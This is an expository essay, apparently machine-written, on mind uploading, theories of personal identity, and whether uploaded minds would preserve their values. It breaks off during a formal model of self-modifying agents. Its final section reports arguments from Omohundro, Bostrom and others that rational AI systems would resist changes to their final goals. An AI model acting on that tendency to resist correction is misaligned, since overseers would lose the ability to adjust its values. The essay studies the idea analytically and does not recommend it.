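# Personal identity and stable values as limits on what uploaded minds would choose to become

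## What an uploaded mind could change about itself

In mind uploading, a machine would scan a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working model of it. The model, called an upload or emulation, would think, remember and feel as that person did. Nobody has made one, but philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have written a good deal about uploads, partly because software, unlike a human brain, is easy to copy, store and edit.

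Ruth, an imagined upload, still loses whole afternoons to grief a year after her oldest friend died. The company that runs her hardware offers to damp the activity in the emulated circuits that produce the grief and leave everything else alone. She would still remember her friend and know that he is dead, but the thought would stop hurting. She can try the edit on a copy of herself first. After a week, the copy reports that she feels well and advises Ruth to go ahead. Ruth hesitates because the copy would naturally recommend the edit now that she no longer misses him, and because Ruth cannot tell whether she would still be herself after it.

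Suppose she refuses, and most uploads refuse most such offers, because they want to remain who they are and keep caring about the same things. Then many kinds of mind that the technology allows would never exist, at least not through people changing themselves. Would uploads refuse, and if they did, how much of the range of possible minds would go unrealized?

### From a brain to a running program

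*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that there was none. Uploads are emulations in this sense. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls them "ems" and defines an em as a computing device that closely mimics the signal patterns of one particular human brain.

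The most likely route to an uploaded mind starts with microscopy, according to *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025). Technicians fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice and marks the synapses, where one neuron signals to another, and people correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain. To make it run, modellers have to add rules for when each neuron fires, how strongly each synapse passes on a signal, and how that strength changes with learning. They get the rules from recordings of living brains or infer them from the anatomy, and then connect the model to a simulated or robotic body. The scan destroys the original brain, and philosophers disagree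 about whether the person survives.

### What software adds to a human life

According to Hanson, a copy of an upload starts with exactly the same memories and habits as its original, and the two then diverge. A copy that nobody runs is a saved state, a record of an upload at one moment that can be run again later. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own time. Ruth could therefore accept the edit for a month and then have the company restart the version saved before it. This would not quite undo her choice, because the restarted Ruth never lived through the month, and the Ruth who did either stops or carries on as a second person.

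An upload could also change its speed. Hanson takes the cost of running one to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range. His "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed and so lives through almost three years in a calendar day. Even a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year, as Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. Speed matters to anyone who worries about gradual change because a fast upload has far more subjective time in which to change.

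Deletion is less final than death if other copies or saved states remain. In Hanson's scenario, uploads routinely make copies that end after a short task, and they regard each copy's time as a part of their lives they choose not to remember. An upload that wanted to end its existence permanently would have to ask its operator to destroy its backups too, a request Linssen and Koene compare to euthanasia.

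Self-modification is a mind's deliberate change to its own abilities, emotions, memories or values. Humans do this slowly and imprecisely through study, therapy and drugs. An upload could alter the variables of its own brain model. Sotala mentions edits that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic engineering, and Linssen and Koene describe replacing every neuron of one type, region by region, with a variant from a library.

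Writers disagree about how much of itself an upload could usefully edit. Hanson allows only "a limited set of tweaks", because brains are complex and people still understand them poorly, though one of his forecasts assumes a thousand useful tweaks. Sotala also thinks uploads might struggle to understand their own architecture, but he describes a way around the problem, which he takes from Carl Shulman. An upload could make thousands or even millions of copies, try a different change on each, test them over a long period and delete the failures. This kind of trial and error doesn't require a theory of the brain, but it does require a test for whatever the upload cares about. Reasoning speed is much easier to test than whether a copy still loves its children.

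### Kinds of self-modification

Edits to skill and speed seem the most harmless. Ruth might double her working memory or buy fluency in Portuguese. Sotala also discusses entirely new mental modules, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would process computer code as the visual cortex processes sight. With one, Ruth might perceive that two differently written programs do the same thing, much as she now sees that a shirt is the same blue in sunlight and lamplight.

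Mood is a passing state, such as tiredness or boredom, that affects everything else. Sotala reports two remedies from Shulman. An upload could save a copy of itself while rested and eager, work until it tired, and then have someone delete the tired version and restart the rested copy. Or it could edit out the neural effects of fatigue directly. Unlike restoring a saved copy, direct editing changes the mind's design, but it keeps the memories formed since the copy was made.

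An edit to memory might remove the hour at the hospital when Ruth's friend died, or add a holiday she never took. The company instead offered to edit her emotions, meaning her lasting dispositions to feel certain things about certain people.

Final values, the things a mind wants for their own sake, lie deeper still. If Ruth wants her friends to flourish whether or not she ever hears of it, that is a final value, and an edit could replace it with a wish to feel content. In Sotala's example of how this might happen by accident, an upload distressed by the deaths of its friends gives itself the delusion that they are still alive. He classes this as wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that its goals seem achieved when they are not. (Linssen and Koene use the word more narrowly, for direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre.) Sotala adds that after such a change, the mind may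 no longer want to undo it.

These categories sort edits by what they affect first, but the effects spread from one category to another. An upload that can no longer be bored may spend a century on one puzzle and end up caring about little else. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster than her family will find it very hard to sustain a conversation with them, whatever she felt about them before the change. So a person who guarded only her final values, and allowed every edit to skill or mood, might still lose those values.

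### The space of possible minds

A mind-state is the whole psychological condition of a mind at one time, including its experiences, memories, abilities and values. The space of possible minds contains every mind-state that could exist, each pictured as a point, with similar states closer together. Ruth today is one point, and Ruth yesterday is another very near it. A human life is a path of short steps through this space. An uploaded mind could also make a long jump by editing itself, split its path in two by copying itself, or start again from an earlier point by restoring a saved state.

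A weakness of this picture is that there is no agreed measure of distance between minds. Linssen and Koene propose comparing an upload with its original by their scores on a large battery of tests, covering memory, language, planning, personality and other traits. These scores could serve as rough coordinates, but they find no canonical battery and no settled way to weigh one score against another. Physical difference is a poor substitute, because moving Ruth to new hardware might alter every component without changing her mind, while changing one parameter of her reward system might change it a great deal.

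The space of possible minds is also far too large to fill. If minds varied along just 100 independent traits with ten settings each, there would be 10^100 combinations, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most possible minds will never exist, whatever uploads want, because there won't be enough hardware to run them. The more interesting question is whether the minds that do exist would stay clustered around the humans they began as or scatter widely. A mind is reachable for a given person if that person could become it through a series of steps, each of which they would accept. If Ruth turns down the edit to her grief, the minds beyond it may or may not be reachable for her by a less direct route.

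Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether uploads would want to preserve themselves, and if so, whether they would want to keep their identity, their values or both. The second is whether they could. An upload may want to stay the same and fail, because an edit had effects that no test caught or because centuries of ordinary experience gradually changed what it cared about. The third is which kinds of uploads would become most numerous. Answering the first two does not settle the third. Suppose that 999 out of a thousand uploads refuse an edit, and that someone then makes a million copies of the one who accepted. Nearly every upload now has the edit, although nearly everyone who considered it refused. Hanson's forecast of an economy that copies the most productive ems raises a version of this worry.

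### Where brain emulation stands

All of this depends on technology that is a long way off. On 3 September 2026 Google Research announced the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work and mapped the 302 neurons of a worm in 1986. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as the fly. The largest human sample that researchers have imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain according to Zanichelli and colleagues; people had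 fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Simulations are much bigger than maps. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a human-sized brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain imaging to estimate how strongly each small block of tissue connects to the others. Below that scale, the program sets the strengths and delays of synapses at random, and they never change, so the model cannot learn. To save memory, it can even discard the synapses and regenerate them from a random seed when needed, because no synapse in the model records anything about a particular person. Modellers can also use their computing power for detail instead of size. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes one such model, a simulated mouse cortex from November 2025 with almost ten million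 neurons and 26 billion synapses.

In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, separates what was measured from what was assumed in models of this type. In the 2024 fly model it examines, the wiring and the number of contacts come from a real fly. Machine learning predicted which chemical each synapse uses, and every neuron has the same firing threshold because nobody can measure them all. The model correctly traces how the taste of sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis, and experiments on live flies confirmed some, but not all, of its other predictions. Many online demonstrations followed the September map, but "we have not uploaded flies", the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).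 Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

No one has a wiring diagram of a human brain, or most of the other information needed to emulate one. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Current models mostly omit neuromodulators, the chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a connectome would be enough. He finds it reasonable to think that a belief is whatever plays a certain role among perceptions, desires and actions, so the right wiring might reproduce it. He is much less confident that this holds for conscious experience and motivation. If those depend on finer chemical detail, a wiring diagram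 is most likely to get wrong the parts of Ruth that her edit concerns.

### Changed from the start

Linssen and Koene assume for the sake of argument that uploading succeeds, and ask what people would be buying. Fidelity, their term for how closely the upload's characteristics match the original person's, costs money at every stage, so even a working procedure would involve compromises. Running the reconstruction software for longer finds more of the synapses, with diminishing returns, and since synapses probably store memories, missing some could leave the upload with something like amnesia. Halving the time step of the simulation typically doubles the computation, but too long a step artificially makes neurons fire together. Linssen and Koene expect competing operators to sell several grades of emulation, and the cheap ones might predispose their customers to mental disorders. High fidelity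 does not guarantee good performance, since a faithful upload of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

Linssen and Koene also expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift merely because someone has left a biological body. They offer no data for this, and there could be none yet. The idea is plausible, and because of it they suggest testing uploads straight after the procedure, before adjustment to the new life confuses the comparison.

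An uploaded mind that wants to stay the same will try to preserve itself as it is after the scan, including any changes the scan made. If the scan weakened Ruth's attachment to her sister, her upload would preserve the weaker attachment by refusing later edits. She might not notice the change. She could also lose a memory without feeling a gap, and learn of the loss only when her sister mentioned a summer she could not recall.

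## Which changes a person would survive

After the edit to her grief, Ruth would differ from the Ruth who agreed to it. She already differs from the girl she was at ten, though, and nobody thinks that girl has died. She worries that the woman who exists after the edit might not be her at all. Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "the same". Things are qualitatively identical if they share all their qualities, and numerically identical if they are one thing. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. The twin is qualitatively identical to him, but if someone kills Chalmers, he dies even though the twin lives on.

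A theory of personal identity gives the conditions under which someone at one time is numerically the same person as someone at another. An essential property is one that a person cannot lose without ceasing to exist. Turner and Schneider (2020) argue in *Could You Merge With AI?* that knowingly giving up such a property would be tantamount to suicide, even if the person gained superhuman intelligence in return. Philosophers disagree about which properties are essential, so they also disagree about which edits an uploaded person would survive.

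### Bodies, machines and souls

On the biological view, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, a person is a human organism and survives for as long as that organism is alive. She could therefore lose every memory, take on a stranger's character and still survive. But she would not survive uploading, because the scan destroys her brain and the computer running the upload is not the same organism.

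*Personal Identity and the Self* discusses the classic objection that a person, unlike an animal, could survive a brain transplant. If surgeons moved Ruth's living brain into another body, most people would expect her to wake up there. Derek Parfit replied that each of us is only the part of a human being that thinks. Olson (2015) answers that this view has metaphysical problems of its own and contradicts every account on which psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time, including Parfit's. A thinking part such as a brain could presumably outlast all the memories and traits it once supported, so it could persist without psychological continuity.

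An upload is not an organism, so a biological theorist has to decide what kind of thing it is. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, considers whether it would be a soul, a computer or part of one, a pattern, or a simulated object, and finds problems with each. If it is a computer, Ruth would survive any edit that left her on the same machine, even one that replaced her whole personality with her neighbour's, but she would die if the company moved her, unaltered, to a new server. Hardly anyone would dread the move more than the edit, which counts against treating hardware as what she has to protect.

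Dualists believe that a person lasts as long as her immaterial soul does. A soul might survive any edit, or none, and no test could give Ruth a reason to think that hers had stayed with the edited program. Parfit (1982) argues that psychology would still matter if we had souls. Even if identity is something beyond any continuity of mind or body, he says, someone who kept her identity but lost all these continuities could not act, plan or even think. A dualist therefore has good reason to protect her memory and character too.

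Some philosophers, following Hume or the Buddha, deny that there is any self to preserve. Turner and Schneider note that people who accept this can drop the question of survival and decide about enhancement on other grounds, such as how much suffering it would prevent. If Ruth agreed, she could not refuse the edit out of fear that she would cease to exist, but she could still refuse it for other reasons, for example because her grief seems to her a fitting response to the death.

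### The links between one day and the next

Psychological theories of identity are the most likely to rule out particular edits. John Locke tied personal identity to consciousness of one's past, which later writers usually read as memory. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid showed the flaw in this view with the example of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he remembers the flogging, and as an old general he remembers his deeds as an officer but has forgotten the flogging. If personal identity consisted in memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. That is impossible, because if A is numerically identical to B and B to C, then A is identical to C.

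Explaining personal identity by memory also seems circular, since I can only remember experiences that were mine. Sydney Shoemaker avoided this by defining quasi-memory as an apparent memory caused in the right way by an experience, regardless of who had the experience. If the company copies Ruth, we can say that the copy quasi-remembers the funeral without first deciding whether the copy is Ruth.

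In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit uses quasi-memory as one of several links between a mind at different times. Others run from an intention to the later act that carries it out, or consist in someone's continuing to hold a belief, a desire or a trait of character. He then defines two relations:

- Psychological connectedness is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections", meaning links of the kinds just listed.
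- Psychological continuity is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness".

Connectedness counts as strong if the direct connections over a day number at least half of those that hold "over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person". It comes in degrees, and like memory in Reid's story, it can fail between the two ends of a chain even when every step is strong. Continuity holds across the whole chain, so the general is continuous with the boy he has forgotten. Parfit therefore builds the psychological account of identity from continuity. The account also requires that the continuity have the right kind of cause and that it not branch, so that the person has only one continuer at a time.

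### What ninety-nine per cent leaves

Suppose that Ruth accepts one edit a day, and that each edit keeps 99% of the remaining links between her and the Ruth of today. After *n* edits, the share left is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% after 10 edits, 50% after 69, 10% after 230 and 1% after 459.

Each edit, from the first to the 459th, preserves 99% of Ruth's links to the day before, far above Parfit's threshold, so the chain of continuity never breaks. On a theory that requires only continuity, the final Ruth is the same person as the first, although they have almost nothing in common. Such a theory limits how fast she can change but not how much. Requiring connectedness would also limit the total change. If Ruth refused to become anyone with whom she shared less than half her present links, she would have to stop at 68 edits.

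Even the limit on speed is loose. Parfit's test requires only half the psychological links that people ordinarily keep from one day to the next, and since people keep nearly all of them, that is roughly half of the total. An upload that kept 51% of its links each day would pass the test every time and have under 1% of the original links left after a week. A day here presumably means a day of the mind's own experience. Hanson's kilo-ems, which live a thousand times faster than humans, would experience 69 such days in about 100 minutes.

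The arithmetic assumes that each edit affects the remaining connections evenly. If Ruth placed some things off limits, such as her love for her sister and her memories of her mother, her connectedness could never drop below that core. If the first edits changed that core instead, she might feel like a stranger to herself long before the 69th. Counting connections also treats forgetting a breakfast as equal to losing a friendship. Parfit's threshold concerns the number of connections, so anyone who thinks some matter more than others has to add a scale of importance, and Ruth's judgment of an edit could depend more on that scale than on the count.

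Does she stop being Ruth at some particular edit? Parfit discusses a series of imaginary operations, adapted from Bernard Williams, in which a surgeon replaces anywhere from a few to all of one person's memories with someone else's. Replacing one more memory never seems enough to decide whether the person survives. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range the question has no answer, and that someone who knew how many of the original memories remained would know everything there was to know. *What Matters in Survival* states two of Parfit's theses, and the first is that personal identity may be indeterminate in this way.

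Each of Parfit's cases is a single operation on someone who has not been changed before. If the company carried out the extreme one on Ruth overnight, it would break the chain of continuity, and on a psychological theory she would be dead. If it made the same changes over several hundred days, the chain would hold and she would survive, even though she would end up with exactly the same mind as in the overnight case. It is hard to believe that something as important as survival depends on how quickly the changes are made. Continuity may be a reasonable account of how we use the word "same" for humans, who change slowly and die before they can change very much. But an upload deciding what to protect has more reason to look at connectedness.

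### Stories and patterns

Narrative theorists, including Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, think psychological connectedness is necessary for identity but not enough. On their view, as Turner and Schneider explain it, a person must also have a story that makes sense of her life as a whole, and she actively helps compose it. Schechtman thinks that what matters most in experience extends over time, so no set of momentary mental states could capture it.

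For an upload, this would permit some large changes and forbid some small ones. Ruth could tell an intelligible story about mourning for a year and then choosing to stop. She would find it harder to fit in the overnight deletion of one hour at the hospital, which would leave her knowing that her friend had died but not where she had been. This flexibility is also a weakness, because an edit that changed her character could install a story in which the change made sense. Turner and Schneider raise a mild version of this problem with lifelogs, wearable cameras whose pictures can be edited into an account of the wearer's life. They leave open whether such a device strengthens the wearer's narrative or takes over work that she has to do herself.

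Many supporters of uploading think of a person as a pattern that different physical things can carry. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, explains this with types and tokens. Each printed copy of *Hamlet* is a token of a single type, the play. Walker holds that bodily theories of identity are right about tokens of a person and psychological theories about types, so uploading destroys the token but preserves the type.

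Walker supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens predict that you will have a stroke within twelve hours that will dull your memory and intelligence. They cannot prevent it, but they can make a healthy replica of you, provided that only one of the two bodies survives. Most of the people he asked preferred the replica, because more of what mattered about them would survive in it. The sample was informal, and Walker accepts that some people who believe in bodily identity will not be persuaded. If his respondents were right, then when an edit damages an upload badly enough, restarting a saved state from the day before would preserve more of the person than letting the damaged program run on.

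The comparison with *Hamlet* works well for copying but badly for change, because the idea of a type doesn't specify how much a play can change before it becomes a different play. A misprint does not produce a new play and a happy ending probably does, but the cases in between are unclear. If any alteration made a new type, Ruth would be replaced by a different person whenever she learned a telephone number. If some alterations are allowed, a pattern theorist needs a rule for how many, and the obvious candidate is a degree of connectedness.

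Other critics reject the comparison. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract entity, like an equation, whereas a mind exists in time and causes things to happen. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, points out that a book needs a reader. Two people absorbed in the same page of *Ulysses* might briefly have matching thoughts and still be two people. He claims only that identical contents could conceivably belong to different selves, but if he is right, Ruth could preserve her pattern perfectly and still not be the one who has it.

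### One person, two continuers

Ruth could try the edit on a copy first. That would raise the problem philosophers call fission, which is the hardest case for every theory of identity. In Parfit's version, surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body. He supposes that either half alone could support the man's memories and character, so the man would survive if only one transplant succeeded. But both succeed. The two patients cannot both be numerically identical to the man, because they are not identical to each other, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concludes that the man is neither of them and, strictly speaking, no longer exists.

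Yet the man's relation to each patient contains everything it would have contained if the other operation had failed, so a double success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concludes that relation R, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and a person can stand in it to two people at once.

If Parfit is right, Ruth should decide by asking how much of relation R would hold between her and each continuer, not whether the edited copy "is" her. Copying also lowers the stakes of a drastic edit. If the company splits her in two and rebuilds one branch as a tireless mathematician with no interest in people, the other branch still carries on her life, and each has a good claim to be what became of her.

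Not every psychological theorist accepts this. David Lewis tried to preserve the view that identity is what matters by treating the case as two people who shared a single life until the operation. Parfit (1976) rejected this solution in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*. Closest-continuer theorists say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, within certain limits. On their view, the unedited Ruth is the survivor and the edited copy is somebody new. If the company had edited her without keeping a copy, the same edited mind would have been Ruth. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on facts outside her in this way. Uploads would always face this dependence, since anyone with access to the archive could restart an old Ruth and so change who the present one was.

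Mark Johnston, in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves* (1997), accepts that someone facing fission could reasonably care about both of the resulting people as he would about himself. But Johnston argues that this tells us little about ordinary life, where identity may still be what we care about. Fission is a strange case in which our usual concern for ourselves has no clear object, so we extend it as best we can. This reply is persuasive for humans, who do not divide, but less persuasive for a society like Hanson's, where minds split every working day.

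Christine Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that Parfit treats a person too much as a place where experiences happen and too little as someone who acts. Ruth has one body to act with, so she has to settle conflicts among her desires. Most of what she does is also part of something that lasts, such as a career or a friendship, and in pursuing it she already identifies with the woman who will carry it on. Her unity over time comes from leading a life, and listing the psychological links between her earlier and later selves would not reveal it. By this standard, an edit that Ruth chose in order to finish a long project might be more her own than a smaller change that the company made without asking her. Korsgaard's argument does not show that a chosen edit is safe, however, because it gives Ruth grounds to identify with her successor only if the successor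 will continue what she has begun.

### What the dispute over uploading adds

Most of the literature is about whether a person survives the move into a computer. Chalmers defends gradual uploading by imagining that 1% of a man's brain is replaced each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months he is entirely artificial. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he is probably still alive at the end. Chalmers is less sure about destroying the brain and building the upload all at once, though he leans towards calling that survival too.

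Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reply that speed cannot matter if both procedures end with the same physical brain, so either both preserve the person or neither does. They also answer the objection that arguments by small steps can prove anything. For example, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. They say the uploading case is different because everyone already agrees that a heap is not a grain, while the dispute about uploading is whether the two procedures differ in preserving the person.

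That answer does not work for self-modification. Chalmers's circuits leave the man's mind as it was, so after 100 months he has the same memories, jokes and loyalties, whereas Ruth has hardly any of hers after 459 edits. Ruth before the edits differs from Ruth after them as a heap differs from a grain, so a defence of gradual uploading does not show that she could survive gradual transformation. Ray Kurzweil's story of Jack, which Hauskeller discusses, conflates the two. Jack begins with a cochlear implant, adds better vision and better memory, and finally replaces his whole brain. Kurzweil reassures readers that Jack has kept his self-deprecating humour and silly grin, and so assumes that the upgrades left his character unchanged.

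Chalmers briefly asks whether someone could survive enhancements, before or after uploading, that ended in a wholly different cognitive architecture. He thinks it reasonable to say yes, if the changes are made one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Ruth's 459 edits would meet that condition.

One can accept this and still admit that something is lost by treating identity as a matter of degree and survival as all or nothing, as Wiley and Koene do. They suggest that a man of eighty may have kept nothing of his identity as a child, yet nobody would say that the child died along the way. On this view, Ruth could survive all 459 edits and retain about 1% of her identity. The edits would then be acceptable to someone who fears death but not to someone who wants to remain who she is.

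Objections to uploading can also apply to an upload's later life. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, whom Wiley and Koene quote, doubt that a person could jump from a brain to a computer, because the move would be "oddly discontinuous". If jumps in space were fatal, an upload would die whenever its operator moved it between data centres. Wiley and Koene respond that gradual replacement involves jumps too. Each artificial neuron takes over from a cell some 10 to 100 microns away, and over a whole brain these jumps add up to hundreds of kilometres or more.

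Surveys show how far experts are from agreement. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, whose figures Chalmers reports, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological view and 12% the view that identity is a further fact beyond both kinds of continuity. The survey also asked about a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Overall, 38% called this survival and 31% called it death, but the answers depended heavily on theory:

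| View of identity | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 33% | 47% |

By the 2020 survey, the balance had reversed, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival, according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025).

McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later, whether the best possible emulation of their own brain would count as revival. Of these, 73% at least leaned towards yes and 23% leaned towards no. McKenzie and colleagues recruited from the speakers at one conference and from their own networks, and they warn that people who choose this field are likely to be optimists. Even so, a sizeable minority doubted that emulation would be revival. None of these questions covered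 changes after uploading.

Asking real uploads how they felt would not settle whether a person survives uploading. One of the practitioners observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic simply because it was faithful. Turner and Schneider argue more generally that behaviour could not show which theory of identity was true, because an upload, a duplicate and the original person would all remember the same past and believe themselves to be the same person. They recommend "metaphysical humility", and want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to tell customers about the dispute, as drug companies disclose medical risks.

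### Growth that a mind can follow

A weakness of Parfit's continuity is that it ignores whether a mind understands what is happening to it. In the *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* that he and Matthew Iklé edited in 2012 for the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a criterion that takes this into account. Under his proposal, a self persists if its growth is smooth enough for it to understand. A child who becomes an adult over twenty years would normally meet this criterion, but a child who went to bed and woke up with an adult's mind would not.

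Goertzel's test also limits the speed of change, but its limit depends on the mind. Suppose the company removed 1% of Ruth's memories each night without telling her. The chain of strong connectedness would hold, but she would fail Goertzel's test because she could not understand a process she did not know about. A bigger change might pass if she learned what it would do, took it in stages and had time after each stage to see how it had affected her. A faster or more capable mind could also follow changes that would bewilder a human, so the speed limit might rise as an upload improved itself.

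Like the narrative view, the criterion requires the person to make sense of the change. It also has the same problem, which is that an edit could alter her understanding itself. If the company made Ruth less curious about her past, she might find her growth smooth because she had stopped looking for gaps. A cautious upload would want somebody else to check, perhaps a restarted earlier version of herself.

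Smooth growth also doesn't limit how much a mind can change in total. Ruth could understand all 459 of her edits and still end up with almost none of her present links. She could also understand how each edit was making her care a little less about her friends, and by Goertzel's criterion she would still be the same self throughout.

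## The argument that a rational mind would protect its values

Suppose Ruth knew she would survive an edit that made her care less about her friends. She would have no reason to refuse it out of fear of death, but she might still refuse because she cares about her friends now. Writers on artificial intelligence have extended this reasoning to argue that any sufficiently rational mind would protect its final values. The argument doesn't rely on a theory of personal identity.

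The best-known illustration comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), a talk he gave at Stanford University. Gandhi does not want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. We expect him to refuse. In *AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's abridged transcript of the talk, Yudkowsky adds the condition that Gandhi must understand self-modification well enough to predict what the pill would do. Gandhi might be glad afterward that he took it, but he has to decide beforehand, while the idea of killing still horrifies him.

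The argument has five premises:

1. A mind compares its options, including changes to itself, by the values it has now.
2. It can foresee how a change in its values would affect what it does later.
3. A later self with different values would do less for the present values than a later self that still held them.
4. Nothing else about the change makes up for that loss.
5. The mind does what it judges best.

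If all five hold, the mind refuses the change. None of them requires the mind to have good values or to care about staying the same for its own sake.

On the forum LessWrong, a writer called erratio asks whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill, for instance if he were the only person able to kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. The answer depends on exactly what he values. If he wants as few people as possible to die, he might take the pill, provided it prevented more deaths than it caused. If he wants never to kill anyone himself, he would still refuse. In both cases he decides by his present values, so we cannot use the argument to predict which changes a mind would accept until we know its values in some detail.

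### Omohundro and Bostrom on artificial agents

Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which uses "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. He summarised the paper at a conference that March, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), explains that changes to a system's own software deserve special care because they affect everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps the system for the rest of its existence, but a slightly altered goal harms it for just as long, judged by its original goal. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books.

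Omohundro assumes that a rational system has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If the system switched to maximising a different function, it would normally do worse by its current one, so it has a reason to keep the one it has. *Rational agents have universal drives*, published in 2013 by his organisation, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

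Bostrom gave the tendency its usual name, goal-content integrity. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The argument applies only to final goals. An agent will often revise its plans when it learns something new, as Ruth would if she found that her sister preferred letters to visits.

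Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. If others can see its goals, it may need different ones to win their trust. For example, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let its partners verify the change. Others may also simply care what its goals are, and the agent may want to please or frustrate them. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Lastly, if part of its utility function takes a lot of resources to store and will hardly ever affect a decision, the agent may gain more than it loses by deleting that part.

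Omohundro's own exceptions overlap with these. He also mentions saving storage as a reason for an agent to change its values, and he credits Carl Shulman with the case of an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and shows it to its enemies as a deterrent. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a system that has become very poor might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that one that has lost a war might let the victor rewrite some of its goals to avoid being destroyed.

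In most of these cases the agent still judges by its present values. It accepts the change because something else makes up for the loss, so only the fourth premise fails. The exceptions are therefore more important for uploads than they may look, because employers, customers and whoever pays for their hardware could often reward them for changing their values.

The argument also applies to values that seem foolish. Bostrom borrows a character from Parfit who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. If someone offered to cure him of this indifference, he would expect the cure to make him accept aches on Wednesdays to avoid agony on Tuesdays. By his present values that is a bad exchange, so he should turn down the cure.

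Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about artificial agents, whose designers might give them a single clear goal. Bostrom says that an emulation might inherit its motivations from the human it came from and keep some of them even after becoming far more intelligent, though uploading or later enhancement could corrupt them. He also observes that humans often seem happy to let their final values drift. Whether the argument applies to Ruth therefore depends on how closely she resembles the artificial agents it describes.

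### Which values do the scoring

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent does two things at every step: it acts on the world, and it picks the utility function it will use at the next step. A utility function *u* gives each step a score from 0 to 1, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent adds up the scores after multiplying each by a power of a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less:

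total = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the scores at the first, second and third steps. The model does not specify whether the later scores come from the agent's current utility function or the one it will have by then. It also does not specify whether the agent realises that a new utility function will make it behave differently. Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent that differ on these points.

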